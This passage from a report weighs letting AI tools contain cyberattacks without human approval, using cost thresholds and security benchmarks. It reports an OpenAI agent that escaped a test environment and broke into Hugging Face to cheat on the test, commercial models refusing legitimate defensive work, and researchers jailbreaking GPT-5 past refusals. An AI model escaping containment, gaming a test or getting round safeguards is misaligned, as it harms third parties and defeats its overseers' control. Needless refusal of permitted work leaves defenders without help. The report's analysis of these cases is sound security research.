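The triage tool in the earlier invented example escalated 45 alerts, of which 18, or 40 per cent, were real attacks. If each alert had concerned a laptop, isolating all 45 would have cost $5,400 in wrong actions and avoided $900,000 in damage. For the medication server, 40 per cent is only slightly above the threshold. If *D* were $700,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold would rise to 42 per cent and the tool should wait. Hardly any hospital can estimate *D* to within 30 per cent. The rule is therefore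 most useful when the share of real attacks is far from the threshold, as it is for the laptop, and a close result is a reason to leave the decision to a person.

The costs also vary with the time and date. Suppose that wrongly isolating a payment gateway costs $50,000 at three in the morning and $900,000 on the Saturday before Christmas, while *D* is $600,000 at both times. The threshold is then 8 per cent at night and 60 per cent on the Saturday, so a bank could reasonably let a tool isolate the gateway at night but not on that Saturday.

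*D* depends on how long the person takes to answer. Suppose an attack on the medication server does $50,000 of damage a minute. If the manager answers after 20 minutes, *D* is $1 million and the threshold is 33 per cent. The threshold is 67 per cent if the manager answers after five minutes, and 14 per cent after an hour. A hospital that pays for a second on-call manager to get faster answers therefore has less reason to let the tool act alone. Real damage builds up less steadily, since an attacker who obtains an administrator's password can do more in the next minute than in the previous twenty.

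*p* is hard to estimate because a tool's confidence score can't be treated as a probability unless someone has compared it with past outcomes. An average over all alerts may also be wrong for server alerts, because administrators' legitimate work on servers often resembles an intrusion. A team can take error rates from published tests or, better, estimate them from its own incidents.

### Where the rule fails

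The rule fails most seriously when a wrong action could injure someone. To include a death in *C*, the hospital would have to put a price on it. Suppose it chooses $10 million and estimates that one in 1,000 wrong isolations of the medication server would kill a patient. That adds only $10,000 to the cost of each wrong action and raises the threshold from 33.3 to 33.8 per cent. A hospital that followed the rule would therefore keep taking the same risk, and over enough wrong isolations a patient would probably die.

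The energy company's $5 million figure for a blackout may cover repairs and lost sales, but it probably leaves out the losses of people without power, some of whom rely on medical equipment at home.

The organisation should set limits to prevent such harms before it does any arithmetic. One limit might be that no tool may disconnect the last screen from which operators can control the plant, whatever its confidence level. These limits need care because an attack can injure people too. If ransomware reaches the medication server while the tool waits for approval, patients may miss their doses anyway. A ban on automatic isolation would protect them from the tool's mistakes but expose them to a longer attack.

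The hospital can partly resolve this dilemma by preparing a fallback, such as a separate read-only copy of current prescriptions. If drills show that wards can work from the copy for two hours, isolating the server by mistake becomes mostly an inconvenience, and the rule is usable again. Without a tested fallback, isolating the server should still require approval.

A second weakness is that the rule treats each action separately, whereas a tool can make the same mistake on many machines at once. Suppose a tool mistakes a routine software update for malware and isolates 3,000 laptops. Each isolation costs $200 when judged alone, but together they would stop the organisation from working and cost far more than the $600,000 that multiplication gives. A cap, for example ten isolations an hour without approval, limits this damage. It would also hold the tool to ten isolations an hour during a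 real outbreak on 200 laptops, so the team has to make sure that reaching the cap alerts someone immediately, even at night.

Attackers can also exploit a predictable response. An intruder who learns that the tool isolates any server whose files change rapidly would only need to rename a few thousand files to make the hospital take its own server offline. The tool would cause the outage the intruder wanted, even though the alert was real and the tool followed its instructions.

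Finally, the formula compares only acting and waiting, but a smaller action is often possible first. A tool could stop the one process that is encrypting files, end a suspicious sign-in session, or block an outside address for 30 minutes. Each has a lower *C* than isolating the server and may give a person enough time to decide what else to do. Looking for such an action is often more useful than refining the estimate of *p*.

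### The case for early delegation

Supporters of early delegation start their argument with the speed of attackers. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint detection and response software, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this interval "breakout time" and describes the 2025 average as a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

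Defenders have less than the full 29 minutes to respond, because the count starts when the attacker gets in, not when the alert arrives. If the alert comes ten minutes after entry, 19 minutes remain, two fewer than the hospital's analyst needed to get an answer by phone. Some attackers do their damage without spreading. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry.

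These figures come from a company that profits when customers want a faster response, and they cover only the intrusions it observed. A few very slow intrusions could have raised the average, in which case the typical attack spreads in less than 29 minutes. The share of attacks that spread before a person could respond would be more useful for deciding what to delegate, but the average doesn't show it. Even so, an attack that spreads in 27 seconds is too fast for any approval process.

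In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agent had escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat on the test and believed Hugging Face might have the solutions.

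Accounts of the intrusion's dates differ slightly. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dated it from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Reuters' sources said the agent first tried to escape from OpenAI's test environment around that date, which may explain the difference.

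Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The company first detected the attack through language models that sort its security alerts. Responders then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which the company estimates took hours instead of the usual days. The company fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

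In the Hugging Face breach, people were slower than the software. Kaspersky, which sells security software, analysed Hugging Face's report on the attack in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. According to this analysis, Hugging Face's system for correlating alerts detected the attack but failed to get the staff's attention. Automatic defences had blocked many of the agent's requests over several days, and nobody followed this up. The agent had administrator rights within 13 hours.

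OpenAI was slower still. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

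Together, these points make a strong argument for letting AI tools act without approval when an action would do little harm and is easy to reverse. Attack software can run through the weekend without anyone's approval, while defenders who require a person to approve every action accept a delay they cannot control. The harm from that delay is rarely recorded, because a team notices a wrongly isolated server at once but seldom works out how many files it lost while waiting for approval. For low-harm, reversible actions, the tool does not need to be accurate. If its suspicion of a laptop is right one time in 50, it is still well above the 0.4 per cent threshold. Many organisations seem more cautious, since only about half of the decision-makers in Arctic Wolf's 2026 survey trusted AI with even narrow actions.

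The Hugging Face case is good evidence that AI can help to detect and analyse an attack, although it rests on the company's own account. It is much weaker evidence for automatic containment, because Hugging Face does not describe letting AI contain anything. Its remedy was to change its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Thirteen hours is ample time to phone a responder. By the rule above, a faster answer lowers *D* and so weakens the case for acting without waiting for one.

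Automatic containment might still have helped. Kaspersky recommends temporarily blocking or slowing down a user or system that suddenly produces large numbers of errors. Blocking outside addresses would probably have achieved little here, since the agent worked from many short-lived environments. Suspending the first compromised machine, or the shared administrator credentials that the agent had stolen, would have hindered it more. However, the intruder used a single key to register 181 devices without setting off an alert, so a containment tool would have had nothing to respond to at that step.

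The damage was also smaller than the intruder's access allowed. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. Most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini, and a Hugging Face employee told readers that the agent had made all its destructive requests to the cloud systems in a test mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang with the same access would probably not have avoided destructive actions, so *D* for a delay like this could have been much larger than what Hugging Face lost.

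During its incident response, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused a large part of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A hospital that has cut its night shift because it relies on a hosted AI tool to investigate could find that the tool refuses in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the organisation.

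Specialists on a SANS panel disagreed about how much should change because of the incident, although one of the panel's conclusions was that nothing in the attack was new. If so, much of the remedy is ordinary security work, such as storing fewer passwords together and reading the alerts.

### The case for restraint

The best-known example of security software causing the harm it should prevent is CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. The update changed the data that the company's software uses to recognise attacks, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

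Hospitals were among the victims. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, used scans of internet-facing hospital systems to see which services disappeared that day. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption. The researchers counted 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly related to patient care, such as access to health records and fetal monitoring.

The scans could not show whether any patient came to harm. The researchers did not confirm with each hospital that the CrowdStrike update had caused its outage, an omission the company criticised. But external scans miss systems not connected to the internet, so the study may have undercounted outages.

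The outage is evidence about *C* and about how errors cluster, but not about how often AI misjudges an attack. Like CrowdStrike's software, a response tool has privileged access to thousands of machines, and one change by its supplier can reach every customer, as can a change to an outsourced triage tool. A new version that mistook a common hospital program for malware could isolate servers in hundreds of hospitals before anyone had diagnosed the first case. An estimate of *C* based on one mistaken isolation on a quiet night would omit this possibility.

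Opponents of delay can fairly reply that security companies distribute updates automatically because unprotected computers are also dangerous. They can add that the sensible response to the outage was to release updates in stages, as CrowdStrike then did. The equivalent for a response tool would be to try new versions on a few unimportant machines and to cap the number of actions. This argument works well for laptops but is less convincing for a hospital's only medication server, where even one mistake may be unacceptable.

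For energy companies, the most direct advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other US and foreign agencies. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They hold humans responsible for a plant's physical safety, whichever tools are used.

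The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. One reason is that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Another is that an AI system may respond too slowly for a process with strict timing, so speed is not always a reason to use AI. They also want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for when to use it.

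The agencies pay particular attention to false alarms, which in a plant can cause unnecessary downtime or even a safety incident. False alarms also distract operators, who may then make mistakes. The agencies ask companies to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real events, a comparison needed to estimate *p*. This matters more in a plant than in an office, because real attacks on control equipment are probably much rarer than attacks on laptops, and when real events are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

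The agencies prefer that the plant's network send data out to the AI system without giving the system lasting access back in. This would by itself limit what can be delegated to the AI, because a tool connected this way can provide information and recommend actions but cannot isolate a control-room workstation, whatever its settings allow.

The guidance gives only limited support for restraint in incident response. It is voluntary, and it covers AI in plants generally, with predictive maintenance as its main worked example. Isolating a workstation during an attack is a security decision that becomes a safety decision only if operators need the workstation, so a company has to judge which of its machines the warning covers. The agencies also list autonomous defence of office and plant systems as a possible use of AI at the business network level. An energy company could follow the guidance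 closely and still let a tool isolate office laptops on its own.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable loss

Supporters of both positions could accept automatic isolation for ordinary laptops, with a cap, and a rule that no tool should disconnect the last working screen in a control room. Most of the dispute concerns systems such as the medication server and the payment gateway, where both a wrong action and a delay can do serious harm.

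An organisation could settle much of the factual part of that dispute itself. It can check past incidents for how much damage occurred between the first alert and the first action. It can call its on-call managers at 02:00 on random nights and time their answers. A bank can isolate a gateway during planned maintenance to measure the disruption, and a hospital can run a ward from its backup prescriptions for an afternoon. None of this requires buying an AI tool, and the organisation might find that a better phone rota would remove most of the delay.

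Other facts are harder to get. Only the supplier may know how many customers a faulty model update would reach at once. Very damaging mistakes may also be too rare for one organisation to observe, so a year without one is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

Better data would not settle all of the disagreement. Suppose two managers at the hospital agree that isolating the medication server immediately would, over ten years, prevent three serious ransomware attacks and cause six needless interruptions. One supports it because the attacks would disrupt far more treatment. The other objects because the hospital itself would be causing the interruptions, to patients who were in no danger from an attacker at the time. The second manager is not mistaken about *p*, *C* or *D*, and could reasonably still object even if the number of interruptions fell to two.

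The losses also fall on different people. If a bank's gateway stays connected during an attack, the bank bears much of the fraud, but isolating it by mistake hurts shops that had no part in the decision. An energy company that considers only its own losses will accept a higher risk of blackout than its customers would. A security team can supply the estimates, but doctors, plant engineers and those accountable to the public for the service should set the limits on injury and loss of supply. They should do this before an attack, while there is time to discuss them.

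## What tests show about AI in alert triage and investigation

Whether a tool should be allowed to act before a person responds depends on how often it is right about an attack, and published tests give a first estimate. In one, leading models from the second half of 2025 correctly answered about four in five questions about recorded attacks, but even the best completed only a third of the investigations without a mistake. Models did better at telling real alerts from false ones when researchers gave them the relevant evidence. When an older model had to search for the evidence itself, it missed at least 40 per cent of attack alerts with every standard method, although a redesigned process cut this to 3 per cent.

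These tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Researchers can run many models on the same tasks and compare the results, which they can't do with a live incident.

### Questions about a recorded attack

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark, SIABench. The researchers work at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. The benchmark's 25 incidents, with 229 questions, come from free online exercises that train junior analysts, and include ransomware, phishing and hacked servers. The evidence consists of files such as network traffic recordings, copies of a computer's memory, suspicious programs and logs.

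Solutions to these exercises are available online, so a model's training data might include them. To make recall harder, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, removed names and gave the files neutral titles. They also reworded questions that gave away part of the answer. Fourteen security professionals and researchers reviewed a sample of the new questions and mostly agreed that the questions were closer to real investigations.

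Each of the 11 models ran as an agent on a Linux computer with forensic tools. It received one question at a time. For each question, it planned a step, ran a command and summarised the output, repeating this cycle until it answered, gave up or ran out of turns.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.7 per cent of the questions in an average incident, and GPT-5 answered 80.7 per cent. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 71.0 and 57.9 per cent. The other seven models scored below 50 per cent, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 7 per cent.

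| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory forensics | 87% / 86% | 85% / 82% | 33% / 27% |
| Malware analysis | 82% / 92% | 81% / 76% | 42% / 42% |
| Network forensics | 88% / 93% | 86% / 85% | 100% / 90% |
| Phishing, logs and other | 94% / 86% | 55% / 64% | No incidents |
| All tasks | 88% / 89% | 81% / 80% | 58% / 53% |

In each cell, the first figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second for GPT-5. The bottom row weights each task by its number of incidents. The hard column is much less reliable than the others because it covers only three incidents, one per task. Claude's 100 per cent in network forensics there means ten correct answers about a single attack, and its 33 per cent in memory forensics means five out of 15.

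The models answered every question about an incident correctly much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in eight of the 25 incidents, GPT-5 in five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four and GPT-4o in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82 per cent of questions right. With about nine questions per incident, errors scattered at random would have left only about four incidents free of mistakes. It managed eight because its errors were concentrated in fewer incidents. An analyst who relies on such a tool would therefore see more flawless investigations than the average suggests, but also some with several errors.

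### What a single mark means

One exercise supplies recorded network traffic containing a port scan, in which an intruder tries many of a computer's numbered connection points to see which are open. The original question was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, added up the traffic between each pair of computers and named 10.251.96.5, the target of the scan. In a hospital, this answer could lead an analyst to isolate the targeted computer and leave the intruder's machine connected.

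Jajodia and colleagues changed the question to whether there was any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible. This time the model counted connections by sender, recipient and port, and correctly identified 10.251.96.4. A second AI model compared this answer with the stored one and marked it correct.

The mark depends only on the IP address given in the answer. GPT-4o-mini's explanation relied heavily on the 6,365 connections that 10.251.96.4 had made, mostly to one port, although a scan usually involves attempts on many ports. Its weakly reasoned answer therefore earned the same mark as a thorough investigation would have.

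Rewording could also make a question harder. When the question mentioned a PHP file, a type of web page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address that an attacker had visited. But when the question mentioned only "a file", the model searched for programs and compressed folders, found nothing and gave up. Each score therefore depends partly on how much information the question provides.

### How the models fail

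Newer models fail less often, but when they fail, they are more likely to give a wrong answer than to give up. GPT-4o failed on 45.4 per cent of questions and gave up on more than half of those. GPT-5 failed on 19.3 per cent and hardly ever gave up. Most of its failures were wrong answers, and in the rest it ran out of turns.

Wrong answers matter more for delegation than unanswered questions, because a wrong answer can send the response to the wrong machine, while an unanswered question takes up some of the analyst's time. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, total failures fell by more than half, but wrong answers fell only from 19.2 to 14.9 per cent of questions. Safety therefore improved less than the headline score.

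Jajodia and colleagues traced most of the leading models' failures to faulty commands and to mistakes on one question that made dependent answers wrong too. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer questions about what the PDF does. Weaker models also based answers on shallow evidence, such as which address had the most traffic, and the Llama models often repeated the same command until they ran out of turns.

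Results also varied by type of question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about how attackers had scouted a network, but only 71 per cent of those about how the attacker first got in. GPT-5 answered 90 per cent and 67 per cent respectively. A team that misidentifies the entry point may restore its servers without closing it.

GPT-5 at first refused some of the work because it classed the defensive questions as violations of its usage policy. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, so that it could complete all the incidents, and its score therefore reflects performance with safeguards bypassed. A hospital using GPT-5 with its safeguards in place could face the same kind of refusals as Hugging Face's responders did.

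The researchers also checked whether memorised solutions had raised the scores. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on seven network exercises that appeared after April 2024, when Claude's training data ended. GPT-4o's data ended earlier. Claude answered 41 of 68 questions (60 per cent) and GPT-4o answered 25 (37 per cent), compared with averages of 69 and 51 per cent on SIABench's own network tasks.

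Because the ranking stayed the same, Jajodia and colleagues conclude that memorisation had little influence. But both scores fell, by about 8 and 14 points, and either memorisation or harder exercises could explain this. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions in four exercises published after its training data ended, a good result on a small and mostly easy set. The researchers did not run this check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first overall, because its training data ran to July 2025 and few later exercises had verified answers.

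### Finding the evidence

SIABench gives the agent the files it needs, whereas an analyst in a SOC has to find the relevant records among millions of others. Benchmarks differ greatly in how much of this searching they include.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests how well a model reads evidence that someone else has found. Its multiple-choice questions are based on either reports of what malware did when someone ran it in an isolated environment or published reports on attackers' methods. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has two scores. One counts an answer only if the model picks all the correct options and no others. The other gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct options the model picked by the number of options that are either correct or picked. If A, C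 and D are correct and the model picks A, C and E, it scores zero on the first and 2 out of 4 on the second.

Some models can't take in that much evidence. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* left out the malware half of the benchmark because its prompts run to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and the paper's models had been trained on at most 8,000 at a time. A hospital that keeps a small model on its own machines for emergencies, as Hugging Face advises, should check that the model can handle long logs.

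Microsoft's benchmark, *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), is much closer to a real search. It uses logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, stored in 57 database tables. An agent starts with an alert and a question, but has to find out for itself what the tables contain. It can take up to 25 steps before it must answer. A language model wrote the 589 questions from a map of how the alerts, accounts and machines were connected.

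A correct answer scores 1, and an answer that contains only an earlier step on the expected path earns partial credit. For example, the path might lead from a phishing email to a user, then to the user's laptop, and finally to a stolen administrator account. An agent that names the account scores 1, one that gets only as far as the laptop scores 0.4, and one that gets only as far as the user scores 0.16.

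The 2026 version of the paper includes scores for newer models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, averaged 0.293. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.456, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.487 and GPT-5.1 0.582, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.606. Scores also varied by attack, including between two that banks have reason to worry about. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on a fraud involving hijacked email accounts but only 0.545 on the manipulation of a company's financial software.

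The four models tested on both benchmarks rank in almost the same order on each, but they score much lower on ExCyTIn-Bench, even though it gives partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 82 per cent on SIABench and 0.487 on ExCyTIn-Bench, while GPT-4o scored 58 per cent and 0.293. The scores aren't directly comparable because the questions differ, but the need to search through dozens of unfamiliar tables on ExCyTIn-Bench probably explains much of the gap.

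The agents also relied on other software to detect the attack. In a version of the test with fewer steps, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the security alerts and left only the raw logs. It rose to 0.459 when they provided only the alerts. Some of this difference arises because the researchers built the questions from the alerts. Still, such an agent is likely to be weakest when an attack has set off few alerts, which is when an analyst alone on a night shift most needs help.

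An agent that named two accounts could receive full marks even if only one was correct, because security experts considered a list of two helpful. An analyst can check both accounts in a few minutes, but a containment tool allowed to disable both would have disabled one wrongly.

### Deciding whether an alert is real

Triage needs only a yes or no, and some models do it very well when the evidence comes with the alert. In a separate part of SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues gave four models 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic around it. These are the combined results from the two data sets they used:

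| Model | Attack alerts recognised (of 55) | False alarms recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 made the fewest errors overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer attacks. A hospital more worried about missed attacks than extra work might reasonably prefer Claude, although the difference was only two alerts and could easily be due to chance.

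The results were far worse when the AI had to look for the evidence itself. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026). They reported results for 1,247 of the SIEM's alerts, 225 from an attack and 1,022 harmless. Their main model was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and they tried five common ways of organising its work.

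The simplest approach, up to three searches followed by a decision, missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The other four approaches used repeated searching, a majority vote among several investigations, the model's review of its own decision, and a set of checking questions. All four missed more attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2 per cent. The approach with checking questions used more than six times as much text as the simplest one and had the lowest overall score.

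In these investigations, the simplest approach dismissed 80 per cent of attack alerts when no search returned any records, compared with 28 per cent when at least one search did. The model often treated an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened. In the invented hospital, however, a search for the backup account's activity could come back empty because the SIEM doesn't receive that server's logs.

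When the model reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 wrong ones and made 79 correct ones wrong, usually without any new evidence. It also did not consistently search harder before closing an alert than before passing one on, although a closed alert may never get another look.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a process called AIDA to fix these faults. One model investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges that conclusion without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third model needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Again using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 per cent. It escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the standard methods, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

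It is less clear that the debate between models made the difference. In a smaller trial with 54 attack alerts, the investigating model alone caught as many attacks as the full process. The challenger and the judge mainly reduced false alarms, and increased the amount of text about fivefold. A team building its own tool might get much of the benefit from better instructions for gathering evidence.

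The 3.1 per cent is also a poor guide to how AIDA would handle other attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. A system could therefore score very well on this sample without much skill at investigation, although the same approach would fail at any organisation where web errors are usually harmless.

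Nearly all of the attack alerts came from scans of websites for weaknesses, which usually happen early in an attack. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but they are the kind a hospital most needs to catch. In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This result is more encouraging, although both scenarios come from the same family of data.

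Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov gave the models even less information at the start in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (April 2026). Four small models received an invented alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour", along with a brief overview of network activity. They could choose from a set of prepared database searches and look for keywords in other logs. Each model investigated the same half hour of an attack 100 times and the same quiet half hour 100 times.

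Without the searches, no model recognised the attack in any run. With them, GPT-5-mini recognised it in all 100 runs, Qwen3 30B in 95, Claude 3 Haiku in 94 and Gemma 3 27B in 81. The models misclassified the quiet period as an attack in only 2 of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini marked the quiet period "uncertain" every time, so it would have sent every harmless alert to a person. Claude 3 Haiku correctly closed the harmless alert in 89 of 100 runs, Qwen3 in 85 and Gemma 3 in 52.

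Repeating one attack 100 times measures how consistent a model is, which matters because the same model can take different steps on different runs. It doesn't show how many kinds of attack a model can recognise. The models also had instructions to look for repeated login failures, and the attack logs contained 286 of them for a single user. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

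### Studies of people using the tools

In all of these tests the AI worked alone, whereas most SOCs that use it leave the decision to a person. Before 2025, Microsoft ran randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, and reported that participants worked faster and more accurately with it. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey in which people estimate their own savings, but Microsoft sells the product, and the models from that period are now old.

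In an observational study of real work, Microsoft also found that organisations using the assistant resolved incidents faster than those without it. The study measured only speed, so closing real attacks as harmless more quickly would have looked like an improvement. Organisations that adopt such a tool may also be improving their security teams in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

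In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran an experiment with Dropzone, which sells an AI agent for investigating alerts, and reported gains in both speed and accuracy. Dropzone had an interest in that result, so a repeat by researchers with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence than another sponsored trial.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how analysts perform when the tool is wrong. Analysts could do better overall because the tool helps with routine alerts, but trusting it could make them miss more of the attacks it misjudges. A trial can measure this only if it includes cases in which the tool is wrong and reports the results for those cases separately.

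The benchmarks, by contrast, lack human scores for comparison. Jajodia and colleagues compare the models' tasks with a junior analyst's work but don't report how junior analysts score on the same questions. It is therefore unclear whether 82 per cent is better or worse than the hospital's current night shift would score. Giving the exercises to 20 analysts would cost little and make the scores far more useful.

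### From a test to a hospital or a power company

SIABench assumes that all the evidence is intact and accessible. In a hospital, some of it may be missing because the SIEM doesn't receive every server's logs or the intruder deleted traces. The tests provide little evidence of whether a model would notice the gap or invent an explanation to fill it.

The questions also help the model by telling it what to look for. In a real incident, nobody asks the analyst whether there is evidence that the attacker stole passwords, and in the hospital case the hard part was thinking to check for other affected servers. Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge that their guided questions don't capture the open-ended way experts investigate. The models' scores are better evidence for using AI as a copilot that answers an analyst's questions than as an agent that runs the whole investigation.

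Known answers can also raise scores when a test uses them to tell an agent to try again. On ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.56 with a better prompt and up to three attempts at each question. But the agent tried again only when the scoring system had marked its answer wrong, and there is no such signal in a real incident. If a tool closes a real attack as a false alarm, the security team may not discover the mistake until the attackers demand a ransom.

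Some tests include too few harmless alerts to show how often a tool would raise false alarms. GPT-5 recognised all 80 harmless alerts in SIABench, but a tool that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless alerts on average would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. At that rate, the 980 harmless alerts in the earlier hospital triage example would produce about 36 false alarms, twice the number of real attacks that the example's tool caught. Precision would also be much lower in the hospital than in SIABench, because attacks made up 2 per cent of the hospital's alerts and 41 per cent of SIABench's.

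Local knowledge is probably the hardest thing for a public benchmark to include. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) asked 15 practitioners, many of whom protect factories, buildings or data centres, what makes a good report on an alert. One criterion they drew from the interviews was how well the report uses knowledge of the site, such as what a machine is for and how people normally use it. A hospital with a correct answer to the port-scan question would still have to find out whether 10.251.96.4 was an intruder or its own security scanner. At a power company, an unfamiliar laptop connected to a turbine controller could belong to an attacker or to a contractor on a scheduled visit.

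A company can supply some of this information. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving an agent access to records of account roles, each machine's purpose, approved maintenance and changes. If nobody had recorded a contractor's visit, the agent could still mistake it for an attack.

There is very little evidence about OT in particular. One of the seven newer exercises that Jajodia and colleagues used involved a compromised industrial control device, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered 4 of its 10 questions. Both models are now old, and one exercise is too little to show how well AI investigates attacks on plants. Still, high scores on office networks are weak evidence about an energy company's control systems.

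Claude Opus 4.5 is the most capable model in any of these tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released better models since. The best score on ExCyTIn-Bench doubled between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so current models would probably score even higher. A security team can use the published scores to rule out weak models and choose which ones to try.

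## What tests show about AI in choosing and carrying out response actions

A tool can identify an attack correctly and still respond badly, for example by restoring a server before anyone has saved the evidence on it. In one study, two language models drafted response plans for 200 real incidents, and between 36 and 87 per cent of the plans included an action that lacked the approval it needed. A simple rule checker removed all these actions. But the researchers never ran the plans, and tests of AI response generally show more about which actions a tool chooses than about the harm a wrong action would do.

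### Response plans for 200 incidents in a financial-sector SOC

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as copilots on closed incidents from one SOC in the financial sector. The researchers chose the incidents for variety, though most involved malware or suspicious activity. For each incident, a model received the case details, a sample of the logs and a list of five possible actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrators' passwords, block an outside address, and restore a computer. The model then listed the actions it recommended.

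The researchers checked each plan against four written rules:

- If the logs clearly show that an attacker has opened a remote command line on a computer, the plan must isolate it.
- The plan must collect evidence before it restores a computer.
- Restoring a computer requires approval.
- Isolating a computer requires approval.

Each model planned every incident twice, once without seeing the rules and once with them in its instructions, which made 800 plans.

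| Model and instructions | Plans that broke a rule | Restorations removed by the checker | Isolations removed by the checker | Share of analysts' recorded actions in the plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the rules | 36% | 65 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the rules | 87% | 173 | 9 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, without the rules | 54% | 104 | 9 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, with the rules | 47% | 89 | 9 | 74% |

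Claude broke the rules far more often after reading them, while GPT-5.2 improved slightly. Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause. Mentioning restoration in the rules may have made Claude more likely to choose it. Chance probably doesn't explain the result, because the totals barely changed when the researchers repeated the test three times. Each time, the checker removed between 422 and 435 restorations and exactly 35 isolations.

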